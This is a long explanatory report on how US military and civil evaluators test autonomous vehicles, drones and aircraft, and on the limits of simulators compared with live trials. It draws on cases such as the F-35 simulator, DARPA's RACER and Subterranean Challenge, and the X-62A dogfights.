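The most common statistical tests for comparing simulation with reality have a serious weakness. They start from the assumption that the two agree and then look for evidence against it, so a poor simulator can pass because nobody collected enough data to reveal its errors. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), which describes these tests, warns that they are only a guide to a decision.

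The agency could set a stricter criterion and accept the simulator only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average error lay within 3 points of zero. After ten climbs that interval would extend 3.7 points in each direction, so the simulator would fail even if its measured average error were zero. The manual doesn't require this criterion, but it does require testers to report the uncertainty and explain what it means for the intended use.

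### Predict, live test, refine

Validation under the manual continues throughout the life of a programme, with testers repeating a "predict, live test, refine" loop. They simulate each trial before running it, compare the prediction with the result, and use the new data to improve the simulator before the next round.

Comparisons between simulation and live tests can start long before a complete vehicle exists. Engineers might first compare a simulated wheel with a real one on a rig, then test the suspension, and later the whole vehicle. Data can come from the manufacturer's tests, training exercises or combat. Such data may be plentiful, but nobody chose the conditions at random. A manufacturer's demonstration, for example, probably took place on ground where the vehicle does well.

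The loop also uses up data, because the manual forbids testers to validate a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. If they need 32 climbs to validate the simulator, none of those climbs can have been used to tune it.

### Conditions without live data

The manual lists three ways simulation can help in operational testing. It can stand in for enemy equipment that testers can't obtain. It can create situations that are too large or dangerous to stage, or that "other defensible constraints" rule out. It can also add forces that aren't physically available, such as thirty trucks to form a convoy around the ground vehicle. The list omits cost, but the simulation guidebook says testers commonly use simulation when a live test would be prohibitively expensive.

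Live data are often scarcest in these cases. Paragraph 4.4b of the manual directs testers to plan live trials that need as little extrapolation as possible. Where testers have no live data, they can still vary the simulator's inputs, compare it with a more detailed model, or ask experts to review it. They must present the limitations alongside the results. The absence of live data "may prevent" accreditation for those conditions.

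Testers may also extrapolate from live data using physical laws or other well-established knowledge, provided they quantify the uncertainty. This is reasonable for braking distances, but no comparable law predicts the behaviour of software trained to interpret camera images, so this part of the rule offers little help for many autonomous systems.

Under the manual, testers should estimate uncertainty numerically even when no live data exist, and they may use rough estimates based on educated guesses. According to the simulation guidebook, however, a probability distribution can usually describe chance variation but generally not a lack of knowledge. If experts think an enemy jammer would cut the vehicle's radio range by 30% to 70%, testers can simulate both extremes and report both results. But they have no basis for attaching 95% confidence to that estimate, and doing so would make a guess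 look like a measurement.

### The F-35 and its simulated enemy

The F-35 fighter shows why testers sometimes need simulation, though it is only a partial precedent for autonomous robots because it has a pilot. Its testers needed to know how it would perform against dense modern air defences, in which many radars and missile launchers work together. No American test range could reproduce these defences, so part of the evaluation took place in the Joint Simulation Environment, where real pilots fly simulated F-35s against simulated defences.

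The simulator took years longer than planned. In 2015 the programme abandoned a version that the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was developing, and the US Navy took over the work at Patuxent River in Maryland. The programme had hoped to use the Navy's simulator in about 2017, but pilots did not finish the required 64 trials until September 2023. The decision on full-rate production, once planned for 2019, came in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 aircraft under low-rate production.

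To validate the simulator, engineers compared it with data from real flights. They could check whether the simulated aircraft flew and sensed correctly, but not whether the complete simulated defences behaved like real ones, because they had no physical version to compare them with. For the defences, testers had to rely on intelligence about enemy equipment and on checks of individual models. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency now makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. This keeps the decision separate from the people who want the programme to pass, but testers still lack live data on the complete defences.

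Sixty-four trials is also a small number by the standards of software testing. Even 64 successes in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in the simulated conditions was below 4.6%. Simulated trials with human pilots run in real time and need skilled crews, so engineers cannot run them cheaply overnight as they do for the ground vehicle.

An autonomous aircraft could fly many more simulated missions, since it needs no pilot. But its simulator would have to be more realistic in some respects, because a pilot can recognise a slightly artificial radar display and still react sensibly, while learned software may respond to the artificial detail itself.

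### Extra rules for autonomous systems

The second manual, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds requirements for autonomous systems and others that use AI. Testers must evaluate the AI together with the system's other components and the people who work with it. They must also hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, including both examples that resemble the training data and unfamiliar ones.

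Such a set would catch software that has learned only the familiar cases. But it may contain synthetic data, and images from the simulator that the developers used for training would repeat that simulator's errors, even if no image appears in both sets.

Testing continues after the system enters service. The programme must monitor whether conditions have drifted from those in the test data and decide in advance which changes will require new tests. The ground vehicle's owners might repeat some trials after fitting a new camera or moving the vehicle from farmland to desert.

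Paragraph 3.6 deals with simulation. It applies the validation and accreditation procedure of Manual 5000.102 and adds several requirements for mixtures of live, virtual and constructive elements:

- Testers must connect the live system to simulated elements, so that they can explore the operating conditions thoroughly and study failures safely.
- They must keep track of the hardware and software versions in the mixed environment.
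- Validation must concentrate on how faithfully the environment represents both the system's own performance and its surroundings.

The last requirement covers agent and environment together. A simulator with excellent terrain and an idealised tilt sensor would satisfy only half of it.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, could teach the ground vehicle to drive through simulated fences, so the manual leaves out some of the systems that most need careful physical testing. Because the exclusion applies to types of AI rather than types of vehicle, it is unclear what testers should do with a vehicle that recognises obstacles through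 supervised learning but chooses its path through reinforcement learning. They would still have to follow Manual 5000.102 if they wanted to use simulated results for the record.

For weapons, Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, also requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic operational testing. Under the 2023 version, tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the weapon is later changed, regression tests must check that its safety features still work. Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies. The directive would not cover the unarmed ground vehicle, but it would apply if the vehicle were fitted with an autonomous gun.

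The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems covers developmental tests, which help engineers improve a system before its operational evaluation. It advises that simulation is most useful alongside live tests and shouldn't replace them. It also lists less need for "extensive real-world hardware testing" among the benefits of simulation. The two statements are compatible if testers use simulation to identify which live trials they can skip, as the guidebook describes. It also recommends simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer, since a developer may have tuned both the software and the simulator until they suited each other.

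### A smaller test office

The instruction and both manuals date from late 2024 and probably still apply in October 2026. GAO recommended 13 changes to testing policy in December 2025. The department had not acted on any of them by August 12, 2026, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The office that supervises how programmes follow the rules has changed more than the rules themselves.

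On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Director's office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memo containing the order, says that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. The office later regained some civilian posts. GAO gives the numbers by area:

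| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Senator Warren's office and Military Times both cite a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts, so these rows may not include all of them. Even after the partial recovery, the office has lost about half of its civilian posts or more on either count. The land warfare team, which would be the most likely to handle a ground robot, has recovered least, with 5 posts out of 19.

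The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise, and that the office lacked knowledge of electronic warfare, which matters for robots that depend on radio links and satellite navigation.

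The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that manages the department's raw test data. For about two months, staff could not use its central database. The institute also wrote the statistical handbook on which much of the simulation guidebook's validation advice is based. A small office can still require a validation plan, but it may struggle to notice that ten live trials were too few, or that the testers left out the most important conditions.

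GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Military Times notes that GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

Outsiders now have less information about US weapons testing. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon's weapons testing office removed all its public reports from its website. Its annual reports had been one of the main public sources on the delays to the F-35's simulator. According to Senator Warren's office, the reports were all unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version for Congress.

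### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for change on the grounds that slow purchasing is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Soldiers who wait three years for a well-tested robot go without its help in the meantime. The delay can also make test results less relevant. If an enemy changes its jamming methods every few months, the test conditions may no longer exist by the time the robot arrives.

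This argument is strongest for cheap, unarmed machines that nobody rides in. If a $5,000 scouting drone fails on one flight in five, its users can send another, and the failures provide data for the next version. The argument is weaker for a robot that carries weapons or drives among people. It also depends on someone recording the failures and working out their causes, which is not a priority for soldiers in combat.

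Testing can cost less than the faults it finds. Suppose the army plans to buy 400 ground vehicles, and a three-month trial of 90 crossings costs $2.7 million. Finding a fault that would cost $50,000 per vehicle to correct after delivery would save up to $20 million. At that saving, the trial would pay for itself on average if the chance of finding such a fault were above 13.5%. This calculation leaves out any injuries prevented and the effects of delay, and delay could change the answer in wartime.

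Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. According to the critics' letter, the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation by May 2026. The critics also point out that Congress set up the office because rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. The critics argue that the department isn't meeting this requirement.

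The two sides agree on some points. The critics support GAO's December 2025 recommendations, which called for faster, more iterative testing with testers involved from the start. If an independent tester joins early and points out that a simulator lacks mud, the engineers still have time to add it. If the tester joins just before the production decision, the only options may be to delay the decision or accept the gap.

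Simulation doesn't necessarily make testing quicker. Building and validating the F-35 simulator delayed the production decision for years, because the programme had left an essential part of the evaluation to a tool that didn't yet work. To save time through simulation, a programme has to start collecting live data early, which requires test ranges, vehicles and people at the stage when managers are most tempted to delay providing them.

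## How military robotics programmes have tested in practice

The US Army's test centre at Aberdeen, Maryland, used to receive autonomous trucks only weeks before soldiers had to demonstrate them. Testers had to write a safety release for each demonstration, but they never had the time or money to run every scenario, so they wrote cautious releases for trucks they hadn't fully assessed. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes a roughly $16 million simulation project that the Army started in 2020 to deal with this.

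### A virtual leader and a virtual deer

The trucks carry supplies in convoy. A soldier drives the first one, and the others follow without drivers, keeping a set distance and stopping for anything in their path. The Aberdeen team ran the software for the driverless trucks through thousands of scenarios on high-performance computers, and also on a laboratory bench with copies of the truck's hardware. They then tested a real truck on the Roadway Simulator, a treadmill for military vehicles.

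In December 2021 a person drove a simulated lead truck around a digital copy of a 3-mile test track, and a real truck followed it on a treadmill. The team had switched off the real truck's sensors and fed it simulated data. When they put a deer in its virtual path, the truck stopped. The test showed how the truck responded to the software's commands, but not whether its laser scanner would have detected a real deer or how far the truck would have slid on gravel.

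On the bench, testers can create faults that would be dangerous on a road and repeat them exactly. When they blocked all radio messages from the leader, the following truck came to a brief but complete stop. Testers can also corrupt a chosen percentage of the laser scanner's points to imitate dust or electrical noise.

Physical measurements led the team to change the simulator. They had built it on a commercial game engine that models rain, snow, fog and dust badly, so the simulated scanner usually performed better in such weather than a real one. They replaced the engine's weather modelling with an Army model of how light scatters. Engineers check this model against the manufacturer's data sheet, then against laboratory tests, and finally against field tests in clear air and then bad weather. They may have to adjust it whenever the manufacturer updates the scanner's internal software.

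Bergin and colleagues report a study of a truck system that Aberdeen had tested earlier. The study estimated that 2.5 hours of simulation with the new tools would have revealed information that took 8 to 10 weeks to gather on the track, at a fiftieth of the cost. But people who already know a system's faults also know which scenarios to simulate, so the study is better evidence about cost than about whether simulation would have found the faults without that knowledge. Bergin and colleagues still expect live tests to be necessary, though fewer of them. They don't list any faults that went unnoticed in simulation and then appeared on the track, so there is no evidence from the Aberdeen project of how often that happens.

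### Off-road vehicles and simulated enemies

A convoy truck mostly follows roads and a human leader. A vehicle crossing open country must also handle soft ground and choose a route. NATO has worked on the soft-ground problem for decades. In 2018 one of its research groups compared several developers' simulations with measurements of a real wheeled vehicle in Michigan. A person drove the vehicle, so the comparison tested models of wheels and soil but not a robot's decision-making. A later group, AVT-341, studied the mobility of autonomous vehicles, which may have to drive more slowly than the ground allows because of what their sensors can detect.

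The largest recent American effort was RACER, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA (2022) set the goal of driving off-road at least as fast as a human driver. It gave each team the same kind of all-terrain vehicle, fitted with laser scanners and cameras, and held a series of field experiments in different places. The third took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. For the fourth, DARPA (2024) added a much heavier vehicle to the fleet and chose difficult terrain in Texas that was new to the programme.

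The new ground tested whether the software had merely adapted to familiar sites, and the heavier vehicle was in effect a new agent.

Soldiers took part in the last RACER trials. In October 2025 the heavy vehicle carried a rocket-launched charge that clears a lane through a minefield, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*. A month later, soldiers at Fort Irwin used the smaller vehicles for reconnaissance while playing the enemy in a live exercise. This was probably the more demanding test, because the opposing soldiers could react to the vehicles.

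Daigle (2026), in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, reports DARPA's statement that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention. However, a U.S. Air Force caption in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (2025) describes the minefield vehicle as "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions may be fair, since a vehicle can drive itself to the firing point while people decide where it goes and when it fires. The published summaries mostly cover successes and include little about RACER's simulators, so outsiders cannot tell which faults appeared only in the desert.

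Army researchers working on other off-road software have been more open about their simulator, which they relied on heavily during the pandemic, when field work was difficult. In a U.S. Army article, one of them explains that the simulator was meant to check that functions worked at all, and that it only roughly approximated physical conditions. When the researchers returned to the field, they recorded data on debris and undergrowth to train the next version of the software.

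On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles from the RACER programme looked for targets together at Fort Knox in Kentucky. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the Army's own account, describes what was real and what wasn't:

- The vehicles, the hills and the operators were real. Three of the vehicles carried a drone in a closed box.
- The satellite warning that started the mission was simulated, and so was the rocket that "hit" a target about 275 m away.
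- The vehicles drove, detected targets and tracked them by themselves. An operator gave them the mission, looked at a picture of each detection and had to approve the shot.

Before the Fort Knox trial, engineers had tested only parts of the system at company sites, so the trial was the first chance to find faults in the connections between them. The Army mentions none in its account. The Kentucky site also stood in for Europe, because the request had come from the US command in Europe. A simulated rocket is enough to test whether a picture reaches the right person and whether the vehicles wait for permission, but not what a real explosion would do to their sensors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", so the trial didn't test how well the robots would choose targets on their own.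 The organisers planned a further test with soldiers in December.

Testers outside the United States have also used simulated threats. In November 2010, American and Australian defence researchers held a contest called MAGIC in Adelaide. Each team's robots had 3.5 hours to map an area 500 m square and to find and classify simulated threats. A dummy bomb works well here because a robot only has to recognise it.

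The Army has also tried the opposite mixture, with real soldiers and simulated machines. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes a study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and several aircraft, all simulated, against a human-controlled enemy. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became harder. This is useful evidence about how well people can manage several machines at once. But the findings depend on real machines working as well as the simulated ones, which did not face physical hazards such as mud.

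### The same underground task, simulated and real

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, offers the best public comparison of simulated and physical competitions. It included one competition with real robots and another with simulated ones. Teams sent groups of robots into tunnels, caves and underground buildings to look for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and dummy survivors. A robot scored a point by reporting an object's position to within 5 m.

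Open Robotics, which built the simulator, explains in *DARPA SubT Final Competition* how closely the virtual competition copied the real one. Its engineers scanned the real courses and robots with lasers and cameras. They wrote extra software to make simulated radio signals fade in rock and to trigger simulated rockfalls when a robot moved nearby. Teams with real robots supplied models of them for the virtual competitors to use.

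Four teams entered both finals. DARPA (2021) published these scores:

| Team | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | 18 (third of 8) | 30 (seventh of 9) |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 (sixth) | 215 (second) |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 (joint seventh) | 212 (third) |
| Robotika | 2 (joint seventh) | 135 (fifth) |

The total scores aren't comparable because the real robots' final score came from a single run on one course, while the virtual teams ran three times in each of eight worlds (*UAVs Beneath the Surface*, 2022). The teams' rankings are easier to compare, and they differ greatly. MARBLE did best of the four teams with real robots and worst with simulated ones. The rank correlation is −0.32, though with only four teams this could easily be chance.

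The simulator was only partly responsible for the differences between the virtual and physical results. Human operators could help the real robots during a run, but the simulated ones had to complete the whole mission by themselves. The physical final rewarded robots that kept working in narrow, dusty passages, whereas the virtual final rewarded good planning and cooperation across large worlds. Funding probably mattered too, since a small team can write excellent search software without being able to afford robots that survive a cave. DARPA funded MARBLE's real robots but not its virtual entry, and Coordinated Robotics and Robotika paid for everything themselves.

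One of the eight virtual worlds was a scan of the physical final course, so a team that ran the same software there in both competitions would have produced a paired trial. DARPA's list of final scores doesn't allow that comparison because it combines all eight worlds. *SubTGraph* (2026) reports that even within the simulator, virtual teams did better in worlds assembled from standard tiles, the kind they had mainly practised in, than in scanned worlds, though they remained competitive in both.

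### What went wrong in the tunnels

*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes earlier physical runs by CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a team led from the Czech Technical University in Prague. On the team's first run in a mine, a problem with the emergency-stop signal left one robot with eight minutes to work. On the second, a tracked robot found a phone 190 m into the tunnel, but its map had bent downwards by about 10 m, twice the permitted error. The operator needed ten attempts to report the phone correctly.

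Some later failures were harder to foresee:

| What happened | Why |
|---|---|
| A tracked robot fell down a staircase | Its ageing motor controllers reset under load, and the flippers holding it in place went limp |
| A robot tore off its own radio relays | Its software's model of its body didn't include them, and it turned too close to an obstacle |
| A robot got stuck in a pool | None of its sensors could detect the water |
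| A robot lost track of its position | It had hit a wall, and its rotating laser scanner had stopped turning |
| A drone crashed and burned | It struck a beam, landed hard and damaged a battery lead, which short-circuited |
| A wheeled robot stopped working after a cave test | Probably condensation from the cold, wet air |

The fall on the stairs depended on both the robot's hardware and the stairs themselves. After the mine runs, the team had written a recovery program that restarted a malfunctioning robot's software and then its hardware. This only makes the robot stop on flat ground, but on stairs the flippers carry its weight, and restarting their controllers lets it fall. A simulator could have shown this if it had included both stairs and motors that reset under load, but few engineers would think to simulate worn-out motor controllers on a staircase.

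Simulation would not have revealed the loss of the radio relays if the engineers had built the simulated robot from the same incomplete model of its body, because that model left out the relays. However, they could easily have caught some of the simpler mistakes in simulation. On one run, two drones hit the ceiling because somebody had set the wrong flight height, and one simulated take-off in a low tunnel might have revealed the error.

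Fixes made between runs caused new problems. In the mine, the robots zigzagged because they kept turning from one wall to the other, so the team changed the settings that determined which ground counted as safe. On the next run, the tracked robots drove into the walls. In an unfinished power plant several months later, robots got stuck on debris, so the team made them more cautious. The robots then avoided almost any ground that wasn't flat. A regression test in simulation before each run would have been useful, even with crude physics.

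These runs also show how much human help a robot competition can involve. In the mine, the operator did about 90% of the driving with waypoints and assistive commands. The robots' automatic exploration mostly hindered him, because it kept turning them back towards places he didn't want them to search. In the last run at the power plant, one robot went down a staircase by itself after the operator gave permission, and another explored the top floor without help. The team's best scores on the two power-plant courses were 4 and 6, and its robots reported between 31 and 71 objects per run that weren't there.

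As the team had hoped, their robots in the virtual competition didn't break after every mission. But simulated tracked robots differed considerably from real ones, and simulation could be slow. DARPA's online simulator ran at about 3% of normal speed, so a one-hour mission took 30 to 40 hours, and the team could run only three at once. They also couldn't see what was happening in a simulation until it ended. They adapted the software to run on their own computers, where they could pause it, look through the cameras and move the robots. In the final, Open Robotics used 7,781 hours of computation, or about 36 hours for each of the 216 missions if all nine teams completed theirs. Detailed simulation of several robots is therefore much slower than the thousand crossings a day assumed for the ground vehicle.

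Field tests also took the robots to places nobody had yet simulated. In a natural cave in Moravia, the Czech team tried to detect shallow water with stereo cameras, polarised light, car radar and sonar, but none gave acceptable results. Their wheeled robot also drove off the edge of a path there and flipped over, which showed the team that it treated a drop as less dangerous than a wall. The robot survived, and the tests gave the engineers specific problems to fix.

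### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) began in simulation and added real elements gradually, because a fighter aircraft flying close to another can kill both crews, whereas a robot that falls off a path in a cave damages itself.

| Date | What the software flew | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Other programs, then a human pilot in a simulator |
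| December 2022 | X-62A, a modified F-16 | Simulated aircraft |
| September 2023 | X-62A | A real F-16 with a human pilot |

Eight teams reached the simulated contest in 2020, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). The winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five matches, but it had the advantage of complete information about its opponent. The Washington Times (2024) notes that nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations also lacked rules to prevent the software from overloading the aircraft's structure, and engineers added them before live flight. Without those rules, the program could win with turns that would break a real wing, so its simulated victories didn't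 show that it could win with a real aircraft.

DARPA had planned to fly small aircraft next but saved a year or more by going straight to the X-62A. It could skip the small aircraft partly because the X-62A carries safety pilots who can disconnect the software at any time. Air Force Research Laboratory officials say this safety system let them change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, without seeking new safety approval for the aircraft.

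The software flew the X-62A in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real F-16, first defensively, then nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the software during these dogfights.

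The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. (Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, but the official accounts give 21 as the total.) Programs from several companies flew the aircraft at different times. The flights are good evidence that engineers can safely test learned software in a fighter with pilots on board, but no single version flew often enough to establish how reliable it was.

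The flights also did not test sensing, a large part of the agent. The X-62A had no sensors that could follow a nearby aircraft in all directions, so the human-flown F-16 sent its position and movements over a radio link. Hefron told The War Zone for *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies* that this information was noisier than in a simulator. An enemy aircraft would not send it at all. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A lacks. The Air Force planned to test sensing on six other modified F-16s, in a project called VENOM.

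Officials haven't disclosed who won the dogfights. James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that even with good information about the opponent there were "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments". He didn't publicly describe them, so it is hard to tell whether a better simulator would have predicted them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) also quotes the Secretary of the Air Force saying AI "wins routinely" against human pilots. He was speaking before the public learned of the live dogfights and didn't say whether he meant simulated or real ones, so his remark doesn't establish who won the live ones.

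The X-62A has since flown software from Lockheed Martin that tries to evade missiles. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), the company trained the software in billions of simulated missions, and students at the Test Pilot School then flew it through more than 100 test points, each a planned manoeuvre or measurement. Engineers used the flight data to make the simulation match the aircraft more closely. Lockheed Martin says the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", but it hasn't said how often the aircraft escaped in simulation and in flight, which would let others check the claim.

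### Jamming drones in Alaska

In Ukraine, both sides jam satellite navigation and the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. American companies have had trouble testing under these conditions at home because jamming signals spread beyond the test range and can interfere with civilian aircraft. According to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025), testers must get approval from the Department of Defense, and the civil aviation and communications regulators have their own rules. Engineers can avoid interference by feeding false signals into a receiver through a cable, but this doesn't test the antenna or the effects of hills and the drone's movements.

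In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, invited five companies to a remote range in Alaska for four days. Most of them had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Two brought long-range attack drones designed to find and hit targets while soldiers tried to jam them. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that a drone from AV repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. A drone from a second company, Dragoon, flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire.

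The trial didn't establish why. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said that jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways and that it was too early to draw conclusions. The soldiers' jamming equipment also often didn't work, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon overhauls drone policy after Alaska test failures*. If a drone reaches its target while the jammer is broken, the flight doesn't show whether the drone can withstand jamming, and if it misses, jamming wasn't the cause. Testers need to measure the jamming signal that reaches the drone before they can interpret either result.

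The companies improved over the four days, and by the end both drones had hit something and were landing closer to their targets. The Defense Innovation Unit, which wanted to see whether engineers could fix a problem overnight, regards that as normal for a prototype. The trial failed as a test of finished weapons, but it was more successful as a way to find out early that the designs weren't ready.

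Two Ukrainian companies had contracts for the same project but tested at home, where they could fly their drones in real operations. One had already met its contract requirements, while the other had to rebuild after a Russian attack destroyed its factory. In combat, these companies face realistic jamming every day from an opponent who changes methods, which no American range can offer. However, they have less control over the conditions. They cannot repeat a particular jamming signal, and they may recover no data from a drone lost over enemy territory.

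The US military has begun to build better test sites. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025) describes how soldiers and drone companies worked with jamming equipment at another Alaskan range, near Fort Greely, in late 2025. The journalist Eve Sampson reports that US Special Operations Command wants an "Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground" at a NASA site in Mississippi, which already has a large area of restricted airspace.

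### Buying drones by competition

The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme uses physical competitions called gauntlets to decide which small attack drones to buy. According to an official account published by Alaska Native News, 49 companies with 79 designs took part in the 2026 qualifying round for the second gauntlet, held at Camp Grayling in Michigan. Each company brought 20 drones, and the tasks included long-range strikes and attacks at close quarters.

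That comes to about 12 drones per design. If all 12 hit their targets, testers could say with 95% confidence only that the design misses less than 22% of the time. The second gauntlet requires 120 drones from each entrant. If all 120 were the same design and hit their targets in the same task, the figure would fall to 2.5%. But the organisers also planned night flights and attacks in confined spaces, so each task would get only a share of the drones. This may still be enough to choose among $5,000 drones, because a competition only has to find the better designs.

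After the first gauntlet, the Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones, and it planned to order 60,000 more in September 2026. The size of these orders doesn't measure how well the drones performed, and the official account omits hit rates and how much of the flying the drones did themselves. If soldiers steered them by video, the flights tested the motors, the radio links and the soldiers' skill but not autonomy. The programme aims to field "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027, and results from piloted flights won't show whether those drones can find their own targets.

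The officials who run such events accept that small drones need a different kind of test. In July 2026 another event, at Edwards Air Force Base, collected flight data and users' opinions for a shared database. According to DVIDS's *'Game of Drones' highlights Edwards Air Force Base*, its sponsors hope eventually to "crowdsource operational testing" among companies, government and troops. Many users would meet more varied conditions than one test team could arrange. They would also need to record failures in the same way and note each drone's software version, or the database would mix results from different systems.

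### Accidents with Navy boats

Tests at sea have produced some of the most visible failures. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two autonomous boats, one built by Saronic and the other by its rival BlackSea, had collided in July during a US Navy test off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, the other ran into its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed boat was towing it. The crewed boat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

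Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Neither accident depended on waves or weather that are difficult to model. A simulator could easily include a stalled boat in another's path, and a hardware-in-the-loop test might have revealed communication failures between the two suppliers' systems. The towing accident would have been harder to anticipate, because an engineer might not expect the autonomy software to matter while a boat is under tow. The public reports don't describe the simulations the boats had passed, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the simulators were inaccurate or the testers hadn't tried these situations.

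### Why the published faults are hard to compare

The underground robots have by far the longest public list of faults, but they weren't necessarily the least reliable machines. University engineers wrote the list, and they have good reason to explain failures in detail because other researchers can learn from them. Companies hoping for orders have less reason to, and some results of the air combat flights are secret. A programme with no published faults, such as the Fort Knox experiment, may have had none or may not have reported them.

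Many of the known failures happened when one part of a system interacted with another, or with something the engineers hadn't planned for, such as a motor restarting on a staircase or a boat on a tow rope. Only a few, such as the undetected water and the condensation, involved physics that would be hard to simulate. The others came to light mainly because a physical trial put all the parts together in a real place.

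Researchers counted how many field faults simulation reproduced for the weeding robot Oz, but outsiders can't do the same for the military programmes because none of these public accounts gives results for the same software in matching real and simulated situations. The programmes themselves may well have the data, particularly the Subterranean Challenge, with its scanned final course, and the X-62A, with its recorded flights.

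## How road, aviation and space evaluators divide the work

A manufacturer that uses simulated tests to get a driverless vehicle approved in the European Union has to show the authorities how closely the simulator's results match those of physical tests. The public accounts of the military programmes leave out this comparison. Civil evaluators also differ from one another, because a carmaker can test on the roads where its vehicles will work, while the engineers of a Mars helicopter can't test on Mars.

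### The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes technical rules that many countries apply to cars. In June 2026 it approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One version, the UN Regulation, is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. The other, the Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

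Both combine five kinds of evidence. For a driverless shuttle bus, they would work like this:

- **Audit:** an assessor examines how the manufacturer finds hazards, controls software changes and deals with faults.
- **Simulation:** the manufacturer runs the bus's software through thousands of traffic situations.
- **Track tests:** the real bus meets dummy pedestrians and cyclists on a closed site.
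- **Public-road tests:** the bus drives in ordinary traffic.
- **Monitoring in service:** the manufacturer keeps collecting and reporting data after passengers start using the bus.

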